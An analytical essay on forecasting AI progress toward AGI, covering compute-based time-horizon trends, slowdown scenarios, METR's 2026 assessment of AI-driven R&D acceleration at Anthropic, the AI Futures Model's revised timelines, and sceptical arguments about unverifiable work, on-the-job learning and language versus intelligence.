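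Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained the same way. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in a roughly straight line across four orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened slightly at the top, and the data cover only two families, so they don't treat the result as decisive.

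The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. Models then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more progress remains to be made when the slowdown starts. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening suggests, even a one-week horizon at 50% success is delayed by seven years instead of two. Including human researchers as a separate input makes little difference. Halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

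The model's starting trend, in which time horizons double every seven months, is out of date. Horizons began to grow much faster in 2024, although training compute kept growing about fivefold a year and growth in chip sales slowed. This conflicts with the theory that horizon growth is strictly proportional to compute growth. The one-off expansion of reinforcement learning may explain the faster growth, in which case the theory could still hold once that expansion is over. The model also assumes that compute limits research, so it leaves out the possibility that AI researchers will speed up progress by themselves.

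### The yearlong-task projection with a slowdown in 2029

At a constant four months per doubling, models go from three-hour tasks in September 2026 to yearlong ones in November 2029. Now suppose compute grows threefold a year until January 2029 and 1.5-fold after that, and that progress slows in proportion. The new pace is

log 1.5 ÷ log 3 = 0.37

of the old one, so each doubling takes 10.8 months instead of four. Models complete seven of the 9.4 doublings in the 28 months before the slowdown. The other 2.4 take 26 months, which moves the date to March 2031.

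The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Threshold (80% success) | Doubling time before 2029 | No slowdown | Slowdown in January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work | 4 months | August 2028 | August 2028 |
| A year of work | 4 months | November 2029 | March 2031 |
| A month of work | 7 months | February 2030 | November 2031 |
| A year of work | 7 months | March 2032 | July 2037 |

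On the fast trend, models reach monthlong tasks before the slowdown starts, so it doesn't delay that date. The slowdown delays yearlong tasks by more than five years on the slow trend.

The forecast depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows too. If efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of ninefold. On the fast trend, models would reach yearlong tasks in March 2030, a delay of only four months. When the slowdown starts matters even more. If everything slowed in proportion from January 2028, the date would be November 2032.

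A slowdown also makes the choice of threshold more important. On the fast trend, doubling the horizon that AGI is assumed to require delays its forecast arrival by four months if that arrival falls before January 2029, and by almost 11 months if it falls after.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found a delay of similar size using a more detailed model in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They had estimated that AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, they moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

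### AGI by 2030 or slower progress

80,000 Hours says that AI will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or improve much more slowly afterwards. The claim that growth in inputs will slow is fairly well supported. By about 2030, TSMC could run out of phone-chip capacity to switch to AI chips, and the leading developers could become unable to take a larger share of the world's chips. New factories take years to build. Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* describes a study for Google DeepMind that found the obstacles to continued scaling through 2030 could probably be overcome, which is compatible with a slowdown soon afterwards.

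But AGI and a slowdown could both happen, or neither could. Growth in compute could slow in 2029 and models could still become able to do yearlong tasks in 2031, as in the calculation above. AI could also fall short of AGI and still earn enough to pay for new factories and power plants, allowing compute to keep growing rapidly into the 2030s. 80,000 Hours itself gives roughly a 40% chance to transformative AI within the next few years and 30% to a slower path that reaches it before 2036, and says these numbers can shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

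A slowdown would not necessarily stop progress. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because constant spending would still add to the stock of chips, chips would keep improving, and researchers could keep training new models with the compute they had.

Suppose the chance of reaching AGI in any year is proportional to that year's progress, and is 10% a year at the current pace. At 37% of that pace, the chance would be 3.7% a year. The chance of reaching AGI within ten years would then be 31%, compared with 65% without the slowdown. If 2030 passed without AGI, forecasters would have good reason to move their dates back by several years, but not to rule out the 2030s.

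## When AI speeds up AI research

In the projections so far, money, chips and researchers set the pace of progress, and the models are only the result. If models also do some of the research, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and a straight line fitted to earlier years gives dates that are too late. The size of this error depends on how much a better model speeds up research. Outsiders had little evidence on this until METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026.

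### The feedback loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) of the research group Forethought divides the loop into three links. A higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index means more research labour, because better models do more useful work. More labour increases total research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments. More effort then raises the score again.

Any of the links can be weak. A model that does better on tests with clear answers may be no better at deciding which experiment to run. Researchers with AI help may think of ideas ten times as fast but still have to wait for chips to test them on. And the easiest improvements tend to come first, so each gain takes more effort than the last. In simplified form,

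time for next gain ÷ time for last gain = growth in effort needed ÷ growth in effort available

Suppose each ten-point gain on an index takes 1.35 times as much effort as the one before, and also lets a company put in effort 1.5 times as fast. Each gain then takes 10% less time than the last, because 1.35 divided by 1.5 is 0.9. If each gain instead took 1.8 times as much effort, it would take 20% more time than the last, and progress would slow down even though AI was helping more with each gain.

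Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a simple formula for the second link, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, quotes:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes software improve 46% faster. Overall progress speeds up by less, because part of it comes from growth in training compute. If software accounts for half of the growth in effective compute, it has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. That takes 7.4 times the labour, according to Greenblatt's formula.

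Cotra gets a speed-up of four to nine times from similar assumptions. She raises this to perhaps ten for a company that has already been moving faster for several months, since it has used up the easy ideas sooner. A tenfold speed-up in this sense gives every researcher the equivalent of ten days for each day that passes outside the company, which is a bigger gain than having ten times the staff.

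### Growth that itself accelerates

If the first doubling takes T months, and each one after that takes q times as long as the one before, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − q^n) ÷ (1 − q)

Take the earlier example of models that could do three-hour tasks in September 2026, with a year of work 9.4 doublings away. If the first doubling takes four months and each takes 10% less time than the last, models reach a year of work after

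40 × (1 − 0.9^9.4) ≈ 25 months

That is October 2028, 13 months sooner than with a constant doubling time. As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks toward zero, so the total can never exceed 40 months. Every horizon, however long, arrives before January 2030. Other values of q give very different end dates:

| Each doubling takes | A year of work | Every horizon |
|---|---|---|
| as long as the last | 38 months | never |
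| 5% less time | 31 months | within 80 months |
| 10% less time | 25 months | within 40 months |
| 20% less time | 18 months | within 20 months |

Nobody can tell these rows apart using the data. METR's January estimate had an interval of 107 to 161 days, which spans almost four successive 10% cuts in the doubling time. Lifland and colleagues say that disagreement about how sharply the horizon trend bends can lead to vastly different forecasts.

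The later part of such a curve can't be literally true. With 10% cuts, models would reach a horizon of a million working years about eight weeks before the end, and an infinite one at the end. Well before that, once the horizon reached about 25 years of work, each further doubling would take less than a month. But training a leading model takes weeks or months, and most new methods are of no use until someone trains a model with them. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

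There is also no reason for q, the ratio in the loop formula, to stay the same. It will rise if ideas become harder to find or experiments have to wait for chips. The curve is reasonable for the next few doublings, but after that it mostly reflects the assumption that q is constant.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speedup was due to AI. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic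 supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the public Epoch index. METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's conclusion that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

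The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method. When METR varied the method, for example by assuming a different spread of task difficulties, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for this. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the first is right, the estimate of 1.9 is too high.

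Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased internal models rule out the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. With public models alone, a sceptic could still hold that view. Adding the latest of the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

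Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In Brinsa's account, one researcher said that people now tried many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI still mostly assists people. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

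Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can see the AECI results, but those are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so confidence in "about twice" depends on trusting METR's judgment of the evidence they can't see.

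There is some reason to trust it. Anthropic's private estimate in August was just below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that private report. The public version said only that the speed-up had not yet reached two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But METR and Anthropic were looking at the same data, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error.

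The latest index scores and time horizons already reflect whatever help AI gave in building the models they measure, so a forecaster should not double the slope of a recent trend to account for AI speeding up research. The trend gets steeper only if that help keeps growing.

### How the AI Futures Model uses coding uplift

The AI Futures Project includes the feedback loop in its forecasts. One milestone is the Automated Coder, which a company would value more than all of its human software engineers. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

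In August, Lifland and colleagues began to favour coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it, as the way to date the Automated Coder. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. With these values, uplift would reach 20 in 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)), or about 21 months, in May 2028.

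The present uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, raising the uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves the projected date from May 2029 to September 2027.

Staff surveys are a poor way to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, said that the company's survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people are bad at calibrating such answers. Measures of output are also flawed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If the exaggeration is constant, it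 matters less for the doubling time, as with METR's human task times.

Lifland and colleagues' August forecasts for the Automated Coder, which also drew on time horizons and revenue, had wide ranges around the medians:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
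| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### Why the November forecast moved to 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount.

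METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. The group took it to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The group therefore had to assume both that AI was already more advanced and that it was improving faster.

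They tried several ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress until AI has the required research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
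| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method gives 2027 even assuming no further acceleration, so the new date does not depend on the feedback loop getting stronger. The dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic.

The last method is the most questionable. It selects runs that were very unlikely under the model and treats an uncertain estimate as fact. If the true overall speed-up were 1.3, which METR would not have found surprising, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2. When a measurement strongly contradicts a model, either can be wrong, and a forecaster should normally settle between the two. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, moved the date later. The group investigated why its August model had missed the acceleration but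 reached no firm conclusion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives the Superhuman AI Researcher somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### Whether experiments hold back the loop

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that experiment compute probably grew faster than usual, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. If experiment compute had grown at twice its normal rate, overall progress under Greenblatt's model would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. After accounting for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI contributed less than half of the acceleration, rather than 80%.

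Tadepalli infers this from incentives, without figures for Anthropic's experiments. If Tadepalli is right, part of the recent speed-up will not last, because labs can't keep shifting chips to experiments for long, just as they can't keep shifting training compute to reinforcement learning.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers as much faster as the loop seems to require. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier used a more cautious figure of seven. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company with a sevenfold speed-up could lose most of its experiment compute and still break even, since

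7^(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 10.8

That means it would give up 91% of its experiment compute before giving up AI. Tadepalli calculates that it would also rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up AI, and suspects that few of those researchers would agree.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3, enough to make overall progress 10% to 12% faster. The comparison is not quite fair, because the answers come from a different company and leave out the benefit of GPT-5.2 itself, which is already useful. But researchers probably think harder when they have to say what they would give up for a tool than when they react to a poll with an emoji.

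OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck that would hold Anthropic back over the following year, but it was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

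### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

METR's findings bear on two separate questions, how soon AI will be able to do all AI research and whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, even with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson calls that acceleration an intelligence explosion. Davidson updated strongly toward earlier automation but only moderately toward an explosion.

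The evidence is strongest for the first link of the loop. If METR is right, about two years' worth of index gains brought far more research labour than Davidson had expected. The third link also looks a bit stronger, since some of the progress seems to have come from AI research being easier than before. If AI contributed little, something else must explain the faster progress, such as more hiring, more experiment compute or higher returns to research effort.

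Davidson changed his mind least about the second link. In the first version of his essay, he wrote that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views, on which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Six days later he said only that it counted against the most extreme of them. The weaker wording is better because the test works only if experiment compute did not also speed up, and Tadepalli objects that it probably did.

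A milder bottleneck would fit the evidence equally well. Compute might limit research to several times today's pace, and a company that has only doubled its pace would not have reached that limit yet. Many new methods may also help only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the switch to transformers. In that case, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of improvements to find. Davidson thinks an explosion may or may not happen. But even without one, he expected full automation of AI research to make progress two or three times as fast.

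In the AI Futures Model, AI that is superhuman at AI research comes to outdo experts at everything through more AI research. Tadepalli objects that people who expect AGI to take decades usually dispute this step. They think AI will also need data from other kinds of work, which faster research inside an AI company may not supply. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at one developer, which provides very little evidence about how long gathering such data would take.

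## Do gains on measured tasks show progress toward general intelligence?

METR limited its finding about Anthropic to well-specified tasks, and nearly every trend that forecasters extend also covers only such tasks. Projecting these trends to AGI assumes that progress on the rest of intellectual work will follow at a similar rate. Sceptics doubt this for several reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

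### Work that a program can't score

Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both require a reliable way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Developers can therefore train models most effectively on the tasks that are easiest to measure. The newsletter Understanding AI describes most benchmark tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified, unlike much of what people do at work. If models improve faster on such benchmark tasks than on other tasks, benchmarks will overstate the general rate of progress even when every score is correct.

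Suppose a program can score half the tasks in some job, so a benchmark would cover only that half. Time horizons double every four months on the scored tasks and every 12 months on the rest. Going from three-hour tasks to yearlong ones takes 9.4 doublings, so models would be ready for the scored tasks in a little over three years and for the rest in more than nine.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls many of METR's tasks extremely unrealistic, and notes that METR itself listed five systematic differences from real work. Programs score the tasks, no other people are involved, resources are rarely tight, a single mistake seldom ruins everything, and the setting doesn't change while the model works. Kwa, West and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such features, adding a point for each one that made a task messier. The average was about 3 points and no task scored above 8, whereas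 they thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Models did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, but their success rate rose about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half. Nobody knows whether it rises as fast on work messier than any of these tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues included harder cases in METR's November update. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5. Evaluators can compare a model's ratings with human ratings, but when the two differ on a philosophical question,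 the human raters could be wrong.

Models have improved at designing evaluations. METR graded newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can presumably clear that bar without being useful to METR. Two verbal grades don't give a rate of progress, so a forecaster can't tell from them whether useful designs are six months or five years away. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

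METR (2026) found the same unevenness when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some of METR's 38 selected hard software tasks that no public model had solved before. But on a separate open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Evidence from open-ended tasks is still scarce. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it had Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks but ran only a few tests itself, including one open-ended research assignment.

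Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they object to what the measurements cover. In their evaluation project, CRUX, leading AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers on it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

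That is good evidence of a gap, although reviewers at the top machine learning conferences reject most human papers too. It doesn't yet show that the gap is growing, because that would take at least two rounds of results. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the newer models' papers within a year or so, the gap will look more like a delay than a lasting barrier.

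### Evidence from less tidy work

OpenAI has tracked how often coding agents finish its researchers' real tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the middle of each band, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than on METR's own tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because any error in either of the two points shifts the curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the bands.

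Still, they help explain why Naam found slow progress in the same company's data. Naam looked at 80% success, and the published comparison implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Agents seem to be getting much better at sometimes completing long tasks, but only slightly better at reliably completing short ones.

Part of this may come from the tasks themselves. Naam discusses the objection that some of them were impossible. If 15% of assignments are broken or too vague for anyone to complete, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. But vague assignments are normal in a job, and good employees ask what their manager meant. Researchers also probably assign harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

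Verifiability also doesn't fully explain why agents do better on some types of task than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users, even though tests can check much of that code automatically. Despite the low success rates, some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

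OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, is the best-known attempt to test a wider range of work. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks took an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

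No program can score a legal brief, so these results count against the view that models improve only on tasks that can be scored automatically. They are weaker evidence against the milder view that models are improving more slowly at open-ended work. Whoever wrote each GDPval task had already decided what needed doing and collected the relevant files, and the model only had to produce one document. The tasks therefore leave out much of the judgment that METR's evaluation-design task requires. This may also explain why models can beat professionals on GDPval, although none in Hong's tests met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

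The verifiability objection therefore seems right about models' level of ability, but its claim about their rate of improvement is unproven. That claim would gain a lot of support if, at the end of 2027, the 80% horizon on real work were still about 15 minutes while benchmark horizons had grown tenfold.

### Learning on the job

A weak ability can improve along a trend, but an ability that models lack entirely may stay missing no matter how much their other abilities improve. In that case, the date of AGI depends on when someone works out how to add the missing ability.

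Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that language models don't learn on the job as people do. New employees are often not much use at first, but they become valuable over several months as they learn how the organisation works and correct their own mistakes. A language model's weights stay the same while people use it, so it begins each new conversation with only its original training and whatever notes it is given. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, then sending the student away and writing instructions for the next beginner. He argues that no set of instructions would be good enough to teach someone this way.

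Most tests compare models with people who are new to a task, when learning on the job matters least. METR's human times, for example, come from professionals who have never seen the project before. Suppose a model starts a job 50% more productive than a new employee and stays at that level, while the employee improves by 5% a month. The employee overtakes the model in the ninth month and by the end of the year is 80% more productive than on the first day. A test on the first day would show only that the model was better. Hendrycks and colleagues scored both GPT-4 and GPT-5 at 0% on long-term memory storage, as we would expect if the models lacked that ability.

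Models can get around some of this by keeping notes, searching old files and reading very long prompts. Customers who switch to a better model every few months also get better work, although the new model has no more information about their business than the old one had. Whether notes are enough probably depends on the job. They may work well for programming in an existing codebase, where most of what matters is already written down, and badly for a sales job that depends on knowing a client's moods.

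Learning from few examples is a separate ability, and the objection that models lack it now looks weak. Models have been able to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt since GPT-3. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by trying things, without instructions, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. The remaining doubt is whether models can keep what they learn this way and build on it for months.

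In December 2025, Patel added an argument from developers' spending. They were paying for practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a spreadsheet or a web browser. Patel reasoned that this would be pointless if models would soon learn like people, because they could pick up such skills at work. The argument is suggestive but not strong, because a developer that trains a skill into a model once can sell it to millions of customers, which would be worth doing even if each copy could slowly learn the skill alone. Patel also expected on-the-job learning to arrive in stages, with a first version fairly soon and the human level perhaps five to ten years later. If he is right about the stages, on-the-job learning will eventually have a trend of its own.

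The most direct test would be to keep one version of a model in the same job for six months, without retraining by its developer. If its work is clearly better in the sixth month than in the first, Patel's objection would be much weaker. Even very high test scores from new models are weak evidence against it.

### Staying on track

In a 2025 "bear case", Thane Ruthenis argued that models never learn a general method for keeping a long line of thought on track. Reinforcement learning, in this view, lets them stay on track only up to a limit, which developers can extend a little at a time with steeply increasing resources. Ruthenis expected models to become reliable tools in the settings where they had trained but to fail elsewhere. Training on checkable problems would not meaningfully improve their other work. Ruthenis thought AGI would need at least one new idea and guessed that it would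 arrive in the 2030s.

Opponents agreed that the ability to stay on track was the one to watch, but thought models were already acquiring it. In their view, practising in many varied environments teaches a general skill, just as running several different projects makes a person better at running the next one.

Gains since then have been larger than the small extension the bear case predicted. On METR's tasks, horizons rose from about three and a half hours in August 2025 to about a working week in late 2026. It is harder to say whether models learned a general method. Developers greatly increased reinforcement learning over the same period, so horizons would have risen similarly even if models had learned no general method and each extension required more training.

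Results on unfamiliar kinds of work are more informative. GDPval suggests that gains carry over to such work to a fair degree, while the rejected research papers and useless evaluation designs suggest limits. OpenAI said in September that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. If a model did months of good work in a field where its developer had built no practice environments, that would be strong evidence against the bear case.

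A forecaster can account for missing abilities and still use the trend. Suppose the trend reaches the threshold in three years, but AGI also needs one discovery, which has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that someone has made the discovery is 49% after three years and 89% after ten. AGI then has roughly even odds of arriving by the three-year date, and the forecast has a long tail of later dates instead of just a margin around year three. The 20% is a guess, and past scores can't be used to measure it.

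### Trends without a mechanism

Even a trend in the abilities that matter for general intelligence only describes past models. A line fitted to results by release date gives no reason to expect next year's model to fall on it, whereas a scaling law at least relates an outcome to an input that a developer controls.

Such lines may also look more regular than they are, because people choose them after seeing the data. Suppose analysts try 20 measures of AI progress, and each has a 10% chance of giving a neat straight line by luck. The chance that at least one does is 88%, and a measure that does is the one likely to become famous. Analysts can guard against this by checking the line against models released after it was published. METR's trend partly passes this test, because models released since March 2025 have kept improving exponentially, though faster than the original line predicted. Luck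 in choosing a measure would not produce continued exponential improvement, but the faster pace means that the published doubling time was wrong within about a year.

Robin Hanson's warning that people misjudge how far this field has to go applies especially to impressive demonstrations. Around 1970, a program called SHRDLU could discuss and rearrange blocks on a simulated table in ordinary English, but its methods didn't work beyond that table. In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter suggested that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Cases like these showed that the tests required less intelligence than people had assumed.

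Something similar could be true of today's tests, including the hardest mathematics problems. But engineers had to build a new program of the earlier kind for each domain, whereas one language model now writes code, drafts contracts and proves theorems. A trend over a fixed set of tasks is also better evidence than a demonstration, because it includes the failures. Hanson's warning therefore gives good reason to distrust one's reaction to a striking new result, but less reason to distrust a falling error rate.

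The usual argument for extending the line is that new methods have turned up whenever an old one was running out. Transformers replaced older networks, larger training runs followed, and reinforcement learning took over when the gains from pre-training seemed to slow. Suppose this has happened four times out of four, and that a forecaster began with no idea how often it should. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a fifth success at

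(4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) = 5/6

and the chance of three more in a row at 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8, or 62.5%. So the record justifies some confidence, but less than the smooth chart suggests.

Past progress in language models may still overstate the chance of further progress. People pay attention to these models because their progress didn't stop, and a fair count would include technologies that stalled. Aircraft got faster for half a century, with jets replacing propellers along the way, yet airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. The new AI methods also arrived while budgets and staff were growing several-fold, so the record doesn't show that new methods would keep coming if that growth stopped.

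How much luck was involved depends on whether progress comes from a few large ideas or many small ones. Ruthenis favours large ones, arguing that nobody invented the aeroplane by improving carriages. The results of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible suggest many small ones. By early 2025, participants had cut the training time 15-fold with 21 separate changes, an average cut of about 12% each. Progress with that many sources doesn't depend on finding any one of them at the right time. There was also no obvious sudden drop in prediction errors when transformers arrived, though errors may have started falling faster. However, the contestants were trying to match a level of performance that other models had already reached, and reaching it faster may not need the same kind of idea as exceeding it.

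Reasoning from mechanisms hasn't clearly predicted progress better than extending trends. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments that large increases in reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025. These had made a 50% horizon of eight hours by August seem possible, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from February's one-hour horizon would have given about 1 hour 50 minutes. Greenblatt put the doubling time in 2025 at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, and saw no very large jumps despite much more reinforcement learning.

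That is one comparison over six months, in which the crude method happened to do better. It suggests extending the trend for a year or two unless there is a specific reason not to, and trusting it less the more new methods developers would need to sustain it. If developers spent much more on training for a year and the leading models barely improved, that would be strong evidence that they were running out of new methods.

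### Language and intelligence

Yann LeCun's objection would apply even if all the trends continued. He thinks that fluent language creates a false impression of intelligence, and that a system needs a model of how the world works to reason and plan. Brain research offers some support. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) cites people who have lost nearly all their language after brain damage but can still do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Early language models were the reverse case, since GPT-2 predicted text better than people do but could hardly reason.

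These cases show that language and thought can exist separately. They don't rule out that a system could learn to think from language, which records a great deal of human thinking.

LeCun has also argued from quantities of data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes deliver 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

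which is about 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest models of early 2024. But children who are blind from birth receive far less data than this and grow up no less intelligent, so the number of bytes can't be what matters. Developers also now train models on images, and on the results of the models' own attempts at tasks.

LeCun deserves credit for predicting specific failures, which makes his view easier to check than most. In a 2022 interview, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object moves too, but he believed that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Models answered the question correctly within about a year. The interview was on the web by then, which weakens the test slightly, but models also handle new variations. His prediction was wrong, and so was the main claim behind it,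 that text doesn't contain this sort of knowledge.

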